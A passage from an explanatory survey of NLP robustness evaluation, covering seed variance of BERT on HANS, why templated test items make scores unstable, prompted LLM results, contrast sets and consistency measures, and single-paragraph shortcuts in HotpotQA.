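McCoy and colleagues reported one score per model in the main comparison. To check how much such a score depends on chance, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples, both set by the random seed.

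On ordinary MultiNLI items, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the items on average. On the non-entailed half of HANS, their accuracy varied much more:

| Non-entailed items | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all templates | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swap only | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase only | 4% | 41% | 76% |
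| Passive only | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, all templates | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, all templates | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Some details of the original results now seem due to chance. The BERT in that comparison scored 16% on non-entailed overlap items and 0% on swaps, well below the averages of 28% and 19% across the 100 copies. SPINN's lead over BERT on subsequence items, 6% to 4%, is also well within the range of the BERT copies. But the main finding holds, because no copy got more than 14% of the subsequence items or 24% of the constituent items right.

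McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training on MultiNLI can lead to many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that which one a model reaches depends on chance. They released all 100 models, and later researchers found signs of two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues in which models that did well on the overlap items and models that failed them lay in separate "basins", which roughly means that a model can't move gradually from one group to the other without getting worse at the training task.

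The spread on HANS is unusual even for BERT. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Base on a paraphrase dataset had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set. The paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar test items, so most of the apparent difference between those runs came from which items happened to be in the test. For BERT-Large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. The differences on HANS would probably also appear on new items from the same templates.

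### Why the accuracy varies so much

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain the instability by how the items vary together. Let C_i be 1 if a training run gets item i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The accuracy on N items is the average of these values, and its variance across runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)\right]$$

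The first sum covers each item's variance. The second covers the covariance of each pair of items, which is positive if runs tend to get both right or both wrong. It is multiplied by 2 because each pair counts twice, once in each order.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and each run has a 50% chance of getting any given item right. The variance of one item is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the items vary independently, all covariances are zero, and the variance of the accuracy is 1,000 × 0.25 / 1,000², or 0.00025. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.6 percentage points. If instead each run gets either every item right or every item wrong, every covariance is also 0.25, so the variance of the accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 50 percentage points.

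HANS falls somewhere between these extremes because its items come from templates. If the 1,000 items came from ten templates, and all items from one template flipped together, the test would be no more stable than one with ten items, and the standard deviation would be about 16 points. Adding items from the same templates wouldn't reduce it. Even an average correlation of 0.05 between items gives a standard deviation of 11 points.

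Zhou and colleagues trained several models with ten seeds each and measured both parts. The table gives their results for BERT as square roots, in percentage points, so the two parts add up only when squared.

| Test set | Standard deviation | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hard SNLI items | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
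| Naik and colleagues' number items | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| AddSent (F1) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Items varying independently of one another account for less than 1% of the variance on HANS. The test sets with the largest covariance were generated from rules by programs, while the hard SNLI items, which people wrote, were fairly stable. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS items in template order, the templates appeared as blocks. Some items from different templates were also correlated. The two items with the highest covariance both tested whether a sentence entails a clause inside it, but the clause followed "though" in one and "thought that" in the other, and their labels were opposite.

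An overall HANS score doesn't show most of the instability. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on all of HANS and found a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On the non-entailed overlap items alone, McCoy, Min and Linzen found a standard deviation of 12 points, with accuracy ranging from 5% to 55%. Those items make up one sixth of the set, so a 12-point deviation on them changes overall accuracy by only about 2 points.

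Choosing when to stop training doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of the HANS items to choose the best saved version of the model from each run, then tested it on the other 20%. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation across runs fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

They advise researchers to run several seeds and to report the independent and covariance parts separately. A large independent part means the model's predictions on single items are uncertain, while a large covariance part means the model treats many items as similar. For the longer term, they recommend test items with more varied words and grammar. They also suggest using such sets to study the effect of changes to a model, rather than treating the scores as benchmark results, because the sets are easy to overfit.

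This is good advice, but following it requires many training runs. With a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, it takes about 36 runs to estimate the average score on the non-entailed overlap items with a standard error of 2 points, and few teams train that many copies of a model.

### Prompted models

Prompting a model without fine-tuning it involves no training seed, but the wording of the prompt can affect the results just as much. For *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built Shortcut Suite, a collection of six tests that includes 3,000 HANS items for each heuristic. They prompted eight models in several ways. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy on entailed items, followed by that on non-entailed items.

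| Model and prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 97 / 99 | 91 / 71 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| Llama 2 70B, question only | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| Llama 2 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 74 / 70 | 70 / 45 | 72 / 25 |

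GPT-4 essentially solved the overlap items, including the swaps that most copies of BERT got wrong, but it still missed at least a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence items. Llama 2 70B's results depended heavily on the prompt. With three worked examples from MultiNLI, it answered "entailment" nearly every time, like the models of 2019. When asked to reason first, it got 70% of the non-entailed overlap items right.

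Reasoning didn't always help, as GPT-4's subsequence scores show. Yuan and colleagues also describe a case where Gemini-Pro was given a sentence in which "the manager near the professor" had recommended the bankers. In its reasoning, the model's output stated that this sentence "simply restates" the hypothesis that the professor had recommended them.

The HANS results only weakly support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. With three examples, Llama 2's scores on non-entailed overlap items fell with size, from 75% at 7 billion parameters to 49% at 13 billion and 4% at 70 billion. But the smallest model scored only 40% on ordinary MultiNLI items, where guessing gives 33%. Guessing among three answers gets 67% of non-entailed HANS items right, so the smallest model's 75% is probably largely due to guessing.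 Without examples, the three sizes scored about the same, between 40% and 42%.

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) used all 30,000 HANS items to test Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The prompt listed the possible answers as lettered options, and the letter with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. The models did poorly with no examples in the prompt and much better with one, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better, so HANS could still separate models of different sizes in 2024. However, the paper plots overall accuracy, which can't show whether the remaining errors were mostly on non-entailed items.

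Because HANS has been online since 2019, Madaan and colleagues also checked whether test items had appeared in training data. They searched the data for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that match the test items, and found almost none for HANS. This is reassuring, but they could only check the data behind two models they had trained themselves, which use the Llama 3 design and have 8 and 70 billion parameters. The result doesn't carry over to GPT-4 or other companies' models. Many HANS sentences are also shorter than eight words, so the search could miss a copy that separates premise and hypothesis with different formatting.

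### Results from 2025 and 2026

HANS remains in use, mostly for studying small models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to measure a known blind spot in Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. The most detailed recent results come from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents an automated method for finding shortcuts and reducing a model's reliance on them. A language model proposes patterns in the training data and writes each one as a short test that a computer can run. The method keeps patterns that are statistically linked to a label, edits them out of sample items without changing the correct answer, and checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts. On MultiNLI, it rediscovered word overlap without any instruction to look for it. Three of the ten patterns it kept were forms of partial overlap, such as sharing more than half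 of the words, and both BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining) relied on all three.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain the models with several methods, using three seeds for each. One method, product of experts, pairs the main model with a simple one that sees only the shortcut patterns, so that learning those patterns does less to reduce the main model's training loss. The table gives average accuracy in percent with the standard deviation across seeds.

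| Model | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 ± 18.9 | 15.3 ± 2.7 | 29.0 ± 1.9 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| RoBERTa | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 5.1 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

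The retrained BERT clearly does better on overlap items, but its accuracy on them has a standard deviation of 19 points across three seeds, so the average could easily be off by 10 points. A weighted version of the same method scored 55.5 on these items and 65.0 overall, the best overall result for BERT. The variation is too large to tell whether the weighted version is better than the plain one.

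Another method, LEACE, erases the shortcut patterns from the model's internal representation. It gave RoBERTa the highest accuracy of any method on all three non-entailed groups, including 95% on the overlap group. But RoBERTa's accuracy on entailed items fell to 59%, and its overall score of 71.6 was lower than the untreated model's.

Seeds are also not the only reason why scores differ between papers. Four teams have now tested BERT-Base after ordinary training on MultiNLI:

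| Study | Runs | Not entailed: overlap | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 1 | 16% | 55% |
| McCoy, Min and Linzen | 100 | 28% | 57% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | – | 62% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 3 | 10% | 52% |

The first two overall figures are averages of the six group scores, and the figure from Zhou and colleagues covers only a fifth of the items. Even so, a spread of 10 points is far more than the variation of about 1.5 points between seeds within one team. Training details such as the number of passes through the data probably explain much of the remaining difference. One of the methods in *UNMASK* raised BERT's overall score by 7 points, to 59.6%, which is still below the score Zhou and colleagues got without such a method. Improvements on HANS therefore mean little unless the same team trained both models in the same way.

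At least one newer small model still does little better than guessing on HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% overall with the prompts from *Lost in Inference*. Strengthening a few of its internal components that handle syntax raised the score to 54.9%, which the paper presents as evidence that those components help with NLI. But each HANS template makes up 3.3% of the items, so different answers on a single template could produce the whole gain.

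Nobody seems to have published a HANS score for a leading model of 2026. GPT-4 was close to perfect on the overlap items in 2024, and today's best models would probably do well on most of the rest. The items and the program that generates them are still public, so a team worried about contamination can produce new sentences from the same templates. A model couldn't have memorised those sentences, but it could still be familiar with the templates, which have been public for seven years.

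## Contrast sets: expert edits that change the right answer

A contrast set starts from a single item in an existing test set. An expert makes one or more small edits to it, usually to change the correct answer. A contrast set therefore usually includes more than one label, whereas each HANS template produces items with only one. A model passes only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

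The idea goes back to the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun whose meaning depends on the difference. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, any clue outside the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so a rule like "pick the nearest noun" has exactly a 50% chance of being right. Systems did little better than chance in a 2016 competition, but by the end of 2019 a pretrained language model fine-tuned on similar sentences scored 90.1%.

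### Pivot, distance and consistency

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to existing datasets and kept both versions of each item in the test. They call the original item the pivot, x. Given some distance d between items, the local decision boundary around x is the set of all items closer to x than a limit ε, each with its correct label:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set is any sample of examples from this neighborhood, typically ones whose label y' differs from the pivot's label y. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every item correctly, including the pivot.

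They illustrate this with points on a plane. The true border between two labels is winding, but the people who wrote the data left some regions empty, so a simpler line separates the remaining points. Test points from the same source have the same gaps, so the simple line classifies those points well too. Adding a few points close to one test point but across the true border shows that the line is in the wrong place.

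There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts, so Gardner and colleagues leave both the distance and the choice of edits to expert judgment. Two experts who edit the same pivot could produce items of quite different difficulty.

### Why the design defeats a shortcut

A classifier that relies only on a cue that the edit doesn't change, such as the word "nobody", gives the same answer to both versions, like the model that ignores the premise in Román Jaimes's pairs. If there are two labels and the edit changes which one is correct, the classifier gets exactly one version right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%.

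A model that guesses at random between two labels is also 50% accurate, but it gets both versions right a quarter of the time. Consistency can therefore distinguish guessing from reliance on a cue when accuracy is the same.

The argument fails if the edit changes the cue along with the label. In one Winograd schema, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. People often repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a model that knows only which words tend to occur together can get both versions right. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard Winograd set.

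The contrast set for IMDb, a collection of movie reviews labeled positive or negative, seems to have this problem too. In one published example, "extremely tolerant" becomes "extremely amused" and "quite sick" becomes "quite happy". A classifier that counts positive and negative words would also change its answer. These edits can still detect a model that relies on a director's name or a genre, but they are a weak test of whether a model does more than count words.

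### How the experts edited DROP

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) is a reading comprehension dataset from 2019 whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its passages come from Wikipedia and describe American football games, census results and wars. Gardner and colleagues knew of several patterns that make its questions too easy. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2, questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage, and many questions need only one step of reasoning. They made three kinds of edit:

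- Adding a step. Questions about football often combined several facts, as in asking for the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns. The editors added similar steps to questions about other subjects.
- Inverting the meaning. They changed "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", or turned "How many countries" into "Which countries".
- Reordering events. For questions about which of two events came first, they swapped the events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or changed their dates.

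Suppose a passage describes a siege in spring and then a naval battle in autumn, and the question asks which happened first. A model that always picks the event mentioned first answers "the siege" and is right. If an editor changes the battle's date to the previous winter but keeps the sentence order, the model still answers "the siege", which is now wrong.

Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edits by type and tested MTMSN, a model built on BERT. Its F1 was 67.5 on edits that added steps, 53.2 on those that inverted meanings and 47.3 on those that reordered events. The low score on reordering would be expected if the model relied on the order of the passage, but only 25 of the 100 edits were of this type.

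### Results on ten datasets

The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested a model that was at or near the best available at the time.

| Base dataset | Task | Edited items | Sets | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
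| IMDb | Is a movie review positive? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
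| Quoref | Questions that require resolving pronouns | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new case | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and MC-TACO, and forms of accuracy for the rest, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Every model scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited items. All ten models date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are evidence about that generation only.

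Edited items might simply be harder or have more wrong labels. To check this for four of the datasets, team members answered at least 100 original items and one edit of each. Nobody answered items they had written.

| Base dataset | People: original | People: edited | Human drop | Model drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
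| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Gardner and colleagues describe human performance as comparable on the original and edited examples. That is fair for IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, but on Quoref human performance fell nearly half as much as the model's, so some of the edits probably made the questions harder or less clear. There are no human scores for DROP and MC-TACO, where model performance fell the most.

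The edits took little time. Gardner and colleagues put it at 1 to 3 minutes per item for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Their totals for individual datasets, which include checking, are sometimes higher per item. The IMDb team spent 70 hours on 588 reviews, about 7 minutes each, and the ROPES team spent about 4 minutes per item. The whole project took roughly 300 hours for about 5,900 items.

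Parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, took longest, at up to 15 minutes per item. The editor had to find sentences where a phrase could attach to either of two words. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, "with local US commanders" attaches to "talks". The editor changed the phrase to "with great urgency", which attaches to "demanded", and then had to correct the grammatical annotation of the new sentence. Most sentences in the test set didn't allow such a change.

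### What a consistency score depends on

Consistency is always at or below the accuracy on the items in the sets, so a low value can seem worse than it is. A useful comparison is the value expected if errors on the original and edited items were independent, which for a set of two is the product of the two accuracies. On IMDb this product is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79.0%, and the observed consistency was 77.8%, so consistency adds almost no information beyond the two accuracy scores.

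The two accuracies also set a minimum for the share of sets in which a model gets both the original and the edit right. If it gets 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits right, that share is at least 10.7%, because the two percentages add up to 110.7%. The table applies both calculations to the five datasets with one edit per set.

| Base dataset | Minimum | If errors were independent | Observed |
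|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| UD English | 10.7 | 29.8 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| ROPES | 0 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | 0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The IMDb figure is slightly below its minimum, which is impossible if all three numbers come from the same reviews. The original accuracy probably comes from a slightly different set.

The parser is the only model clearly below the independent value. Its scores imply that it got exactly one of the two versions right in about 76% of the sets. A shortcut would produce this pattern. Gardner and colleagues think the parser had a fixed preference for each combination of words. For example, if it tended to attach "with" to "talks" after "demanded", it would do so whatever came next.

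Johnson and Marasović (2023) developed this kind of comparison into a measure in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* Suppose a test has n pairs and a model gets a of the 2n items right. If every way of distributing those correct answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly c pairs are completely right is

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

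The first term counts the ways to choose the c complete pairs. The other a − 2c correct answers must go to different pairs, and the second term counts the ways to choose those pairs. Each of those pairs can have its correct answer on the original or the edit, which gives the power of 2. The denominator counts all the ways to distribute the a correct answers.

Relative consistency is the total probability of all values of c up to and including the observed one. For example, two correct answers can be arranged across two pairs in six ways. Both are in the same pair in two of these arrangements, and each pair has one in the other four. A model with one complete pair therefore has a relative consistency of 100%, and a model with none has 67%.

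Johnson and Marasović measured relative consistency on four of the sets. It was close to 0% for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model, although their ordinary consistency was almost the same (17.3% and 17.6%). Relative consistency was also above 95% on PERSPECTRUM and MC-TACO.

A high value is harder to interpret than a low one. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that the formula assumes all items are equally difficult. But an item and its edit usually share most of a passage, so the model will tend to get both right if the passage is easy and both wrong if it is hard. This raises consistency above the independent value even if the model handles the edits no better than other changes. Shared difficulty can't produce a value near zero, so a low value is better evidence of a shortcut.

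The number of items in a set strongly affects expected consistency. BoolQ has 339 edits in 70 sets, or almost five per set. If errors were independent, the expected consistency would be about 0.861 × 0.711^4.84, or 17%, far below the observed 59.0%. This calculation treats all sets as the same size. Variation in size would raise the expected value, but only to about 33% even if half the sets had just one edit. The model's errors must have clustered in certain sets, perhaps because some passages were much harder than others.

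Consistency scores are therefore not comparable between contrast sets of different sizes. A model that gets 90% of items right, with independent errors, has a consistency of 81% on sets of two and 53% on sets of six. The same effect appears within CondaQA, a 2022 dataset about negation with three edited versions of each passage. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini had a consistency of between 55.5% and 69.6% on CondaQA when it had to be right on the original and one kind of edit, and 45.9% when it had to be right on all versions.

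Johnson and Marasović also give formulas for larger sets, but they recommend pairs in which only one item has the feature of interest. In a larger set, a strong result on two of the items can make the relative consistency of the whole set look high.

### Who should write the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators also write its contrast sets, because the creators know best which abilities the dataset should test, and this is hard to explain to crowd workers. The extra work is small compared with building the dataset. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits based on a model's answers, which would fit the set to that model's quirks. They also recommend releasing contrast sets with the dataset, because researchers may draw wrong conclusions from the original test before a later set appears. Their own ten sets all came out after the original datasets.

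CondaQA included its edits from the start, but crowd workers wrote them. One edit paraphrases the negation, another changes what it applies to, and the third removes it. People got all versions of an item right 81.6% of the time, so crowd workers can evidently write usable contrast sets with careful instructions.

Relying on experts makes a contrast set harder for others to extend. When Gill and colleagues asked the editors of the DROP set for their instructions, they learned that the instructions had been loosely defined because the editors were doing the work themselves. Another team that wanted to add similar items would have to guess at the rules.

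### Programs that know the new answer

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) automatically made edits that change the correct answer, without needing a model that can already do the task. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, a program generates both the facts and the text. In one of its soccer reports, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and Amanda Collins scores from 23, so the answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" is Naomi Daniel. If the report says that Daniel "almost" curled in a goal, the answer is Amanda Collins.

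The program works in four steps:

1. It picks a type of question and plans a match in which canceling one event will change the answer.
2. It fills in the players, distances and times.
3. It turns each event into a sentence, using 25 templates and a grammar with 230 rules.
4. It writes three versions of the report: the baseline, a version with one to three modifications, and a control version without the modified sentences.

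The modifications include "almost", "couldn't", "was prevented from" and "lacked the nerve to". The program's plan of events determines the answer to every version, so nobody has to label the items.

The control version deals with a problem that Gardner and colleagues didn't have. Schlegel and colleagues tested models that had trained on other datasets and might never have encountered a soccer report, so a wrong answer could come from the unfamiliar subject. They therefore counted only reports for which the model got both the baseline and the control right, and measured how often it also got the modified version right:

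$$\mathrm{DICE} = \frac{|B \cap I \cap C|}{|B \cap C|}$$

B, I and C are the sets of reports that the model answers correctly in the baseline, modified and control versions, respectively. If a model gets both the baseline and control versions right for 400 reports, and the modified version right for 80 of those, its score is 20%.

Schlegel and colleagues trained 12 model configurations on four datasets and tested them on 4,200 reports. The models scored 19% on average, and the best scored 40%. In 82% of the failures that this measure counts, the model gave the baseline answer, as if the modification weren't there. These models are from 2020 or earlier, like the ones in the ten-dataset study.

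The models had seen words like "almost" in 5% to 22% of the training passages, depending on the dataset. But when Schlegel and colleagues read 647 questions whose answer was close to such a word, they found only one where the word changed the answer, so a model could safely ignore these words in training.

The labels are correct if the program's rules are correct. In the only outside check, crowd workers answered only 100 modified items and got 87% right, with a margin of error of 7 points. The generated text also has its own regularities. A BERT model trained on these reports with the question hidden got 28% of the modified items right, compared with 14% for random guessing among answers of the right type.

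In a 2024 study, Schlegel and colleagues found that models learned to skip any sentence with a word like "almost". They also trained models on the other kinds of modification and tested them on "almost" and "nearly". The more examples these models were trained on, the worse they scored on those words, so they hadn't learned a general rule about events that didn't happen.

Other programs edit existing text, which produces more natural sentences but limits what the programs can change. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) describes an earlier system that rewrote SNLI sentences with a detailed computer grammar of English. The grammar had taken more than 20 years of work, covered seven phenomena such as negation and passives, and could transform only 19.7% of the SNLI items.

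### Edits written by language models

Lin instead used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit 500 SNLI test items with each of the three labels. The model rewrote every hypothesis twice, once for each of the other labels, producing 3,000 items in 90 minutes. A person who needs three minutes per item would write 30 in that time.

ELECTRA-Small, trained on SNLI, scored 89.0% on the standard test set and 83.2% on the new items. Lin reviewed a random 10% of the items by hand and found the quality consistently high, but did not report an error rate. The drop is only 5.8 points, so a small share of wrong labels could account for much of it.

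The edits also lack the main advantage of a contrast set, because they change the hypothesis, where SNLI's best-known clues are. A classifier that ignores the premise can therefore change its answer along with the label. The instructions for entailed items even called for an "obvious" contradiction. Román Jaimes's edits to the premise are a better test for this shortcut.

Lin then added the 3,000 items to the training data. Accuracy on those items rose to 90.6%, as expected since the model had trained on them. On a second set of generated items, it rose from 85.0% to 87.9%.

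Gill and colleagues checked much more carefully what a language model can do. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and CondaQA, and one of the researchers judged 421 questions and 926 edits against the original guidelines. Prompts based on the instructions for human workers gave poor results, so the team wrote new ones and tested each promising version on 16 items.

For DROP, the model eventually wrote questions of nine reasoning types and ranked them, and further prompts filtered out any that were too simple or needed outside knowledge. All 16 questions in the last small sample were valid, as were 88.7% in a sample of about 100. For CondaQA, 72.8% of questions were valid. The filters that worked for one dataset didn't always work for the other. Asking for a list of reasoning types had helped with DROP but made the CondaQA questions much worse.

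When Gill and colleagues showed NLP researchers human-written and generated edits, the researchers generally preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did so because they were simple. But the generated versions were also easier for models, and the models ranked differently on the two versions, especially by consistency.

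Checking only whether the labels are right misses this problem, because a set can have nearly perfect labels and still be too easy to reveal a model's weaknesses. Checking with language models has the same limit. Román Jaimes's panel of models probably removed valid items that models find hard, along with many mislabeled ones. Gill and colleagues advise against using language models to write new benchmarks for now. Their evidence comes from a 2024 model, and newer models may write harder items, but someone would still have to measure the difficulty.

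### Who has used the released sets

Gardner and colleagues released all ten sets, and other papers used some of them within the year. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) included the DROP, Quoref, ROPES and BoolQ sets in their tests of *UnifiedQA*, a single model for many kinds of question. This reuse wasn't fully independent, since Khashabi and Hajishirzi worked on both UnifiedQA and the contrast sets. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used the 700 Quoref items as one of several test sets.

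Both papers scored the edited items one by one, like an ordinary test set, so they did not compare results on an item with results on its edit. Khashabi and colleagues also describe using F1 for ROPES and ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, for DROP, whereas Gardner and colleagues had used exact match and F1. For BoolQ, Khashabi and colleagues list 461 items instead of 339 but give the same earlier score of 71.1, so it is unclear which items that score covers.

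The sets are also small enough for chance to affect scores noticeably. Khashabi and colleagues put the 95% margin of error at 3 to 4 points for each of the four sets. The true margins are probably wider, because models tend to get edits of the same item right or wrong together, as with HANS items from the same template.

The most recent scores come from Gill and colleagues, who ran two newer models on the released DROP set and did report consistency.

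| Model | Year | F1 on original items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN | 2019 | 79.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 70.9 | 35.5 |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 84.3 | 53.5 |

The comparison with MTMSN is rough because Gardner and colleagues counted a DROP answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.8, and a different threshold would change the consistency. Still, o3-mini failed on nearly half of the sets in early 2025, so the DROP contrast sets were not saturated five years after their release. The leading models of December 2026 are far stronger than o3-mini, so we can't infer from its score how they would perform.

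Gill and colleagues also wanted to compare the human edits with generated edits of the same type. Gardner and colleagues had recommended labeling every edit by type, but the released DROP file has no such labels. A member of the 2025 team went through the file by hand and could identify the added reasoning steps and the reordered passages, but could not reliably identify the edits that invert a question's meaning.

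## HotpotQA: challenge sets made for a single paper

HotpotQA is a reading comprehension dataset from 2018 with about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote each question so that answering it would take facts from two Wikipedia articles. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the reader has to go from one article to the other. One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako Yokokala reserve protects. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee.

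In the standard version of the task, each question comes with ten paragraphs. The question was written for two of them, and a search program chose the other eight as distractors for their similar wording. The crowd workers never saw the distractors, so they couldn't check whether the question still required both paragraphs. In the bonobo example, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model can find that paragraph and return the former name without using any information about the reserve.

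About 79% of the development questions are "bridge" questions like this one, in which an entity (here the bonobo) links the two paragraphs. The others are comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first.

### Models that read one paragraph at a time

To measure how well this shortcut works, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, the model gives an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model can't combine facts from two paragraphs, yet it had an F1 of 67.1 on the development set. The best system listed in the paper had an F1 of 69.8 on the hidden test set.

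People often don't need both paragraphs either. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. A second group saw the distractors and the paragraph containing the answer, but not the other needed paragraph, and scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
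| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught? |
| Distractors too weak | 35% | What government post did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) |
| Question gives more clues than necessary | 26% | Which industrialist, the "father of modern American shipbuilding", founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Only one fact involved | 8% | When did a certain album by Poison come out? |
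| Wrong or ambiguous gold label | 4% | – |

Better distractors could fix the 35% of questions in the second row, but not the 34% in the next two rows, which a reader can answer from one paragraph whatever the others contain. Comparison questions are less affected. The single-paragraph model scored close to chance on those that clearly need both paragraphs.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately and only had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. The 57.2% figure overstates how many questions can be answered from one sentence, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers.

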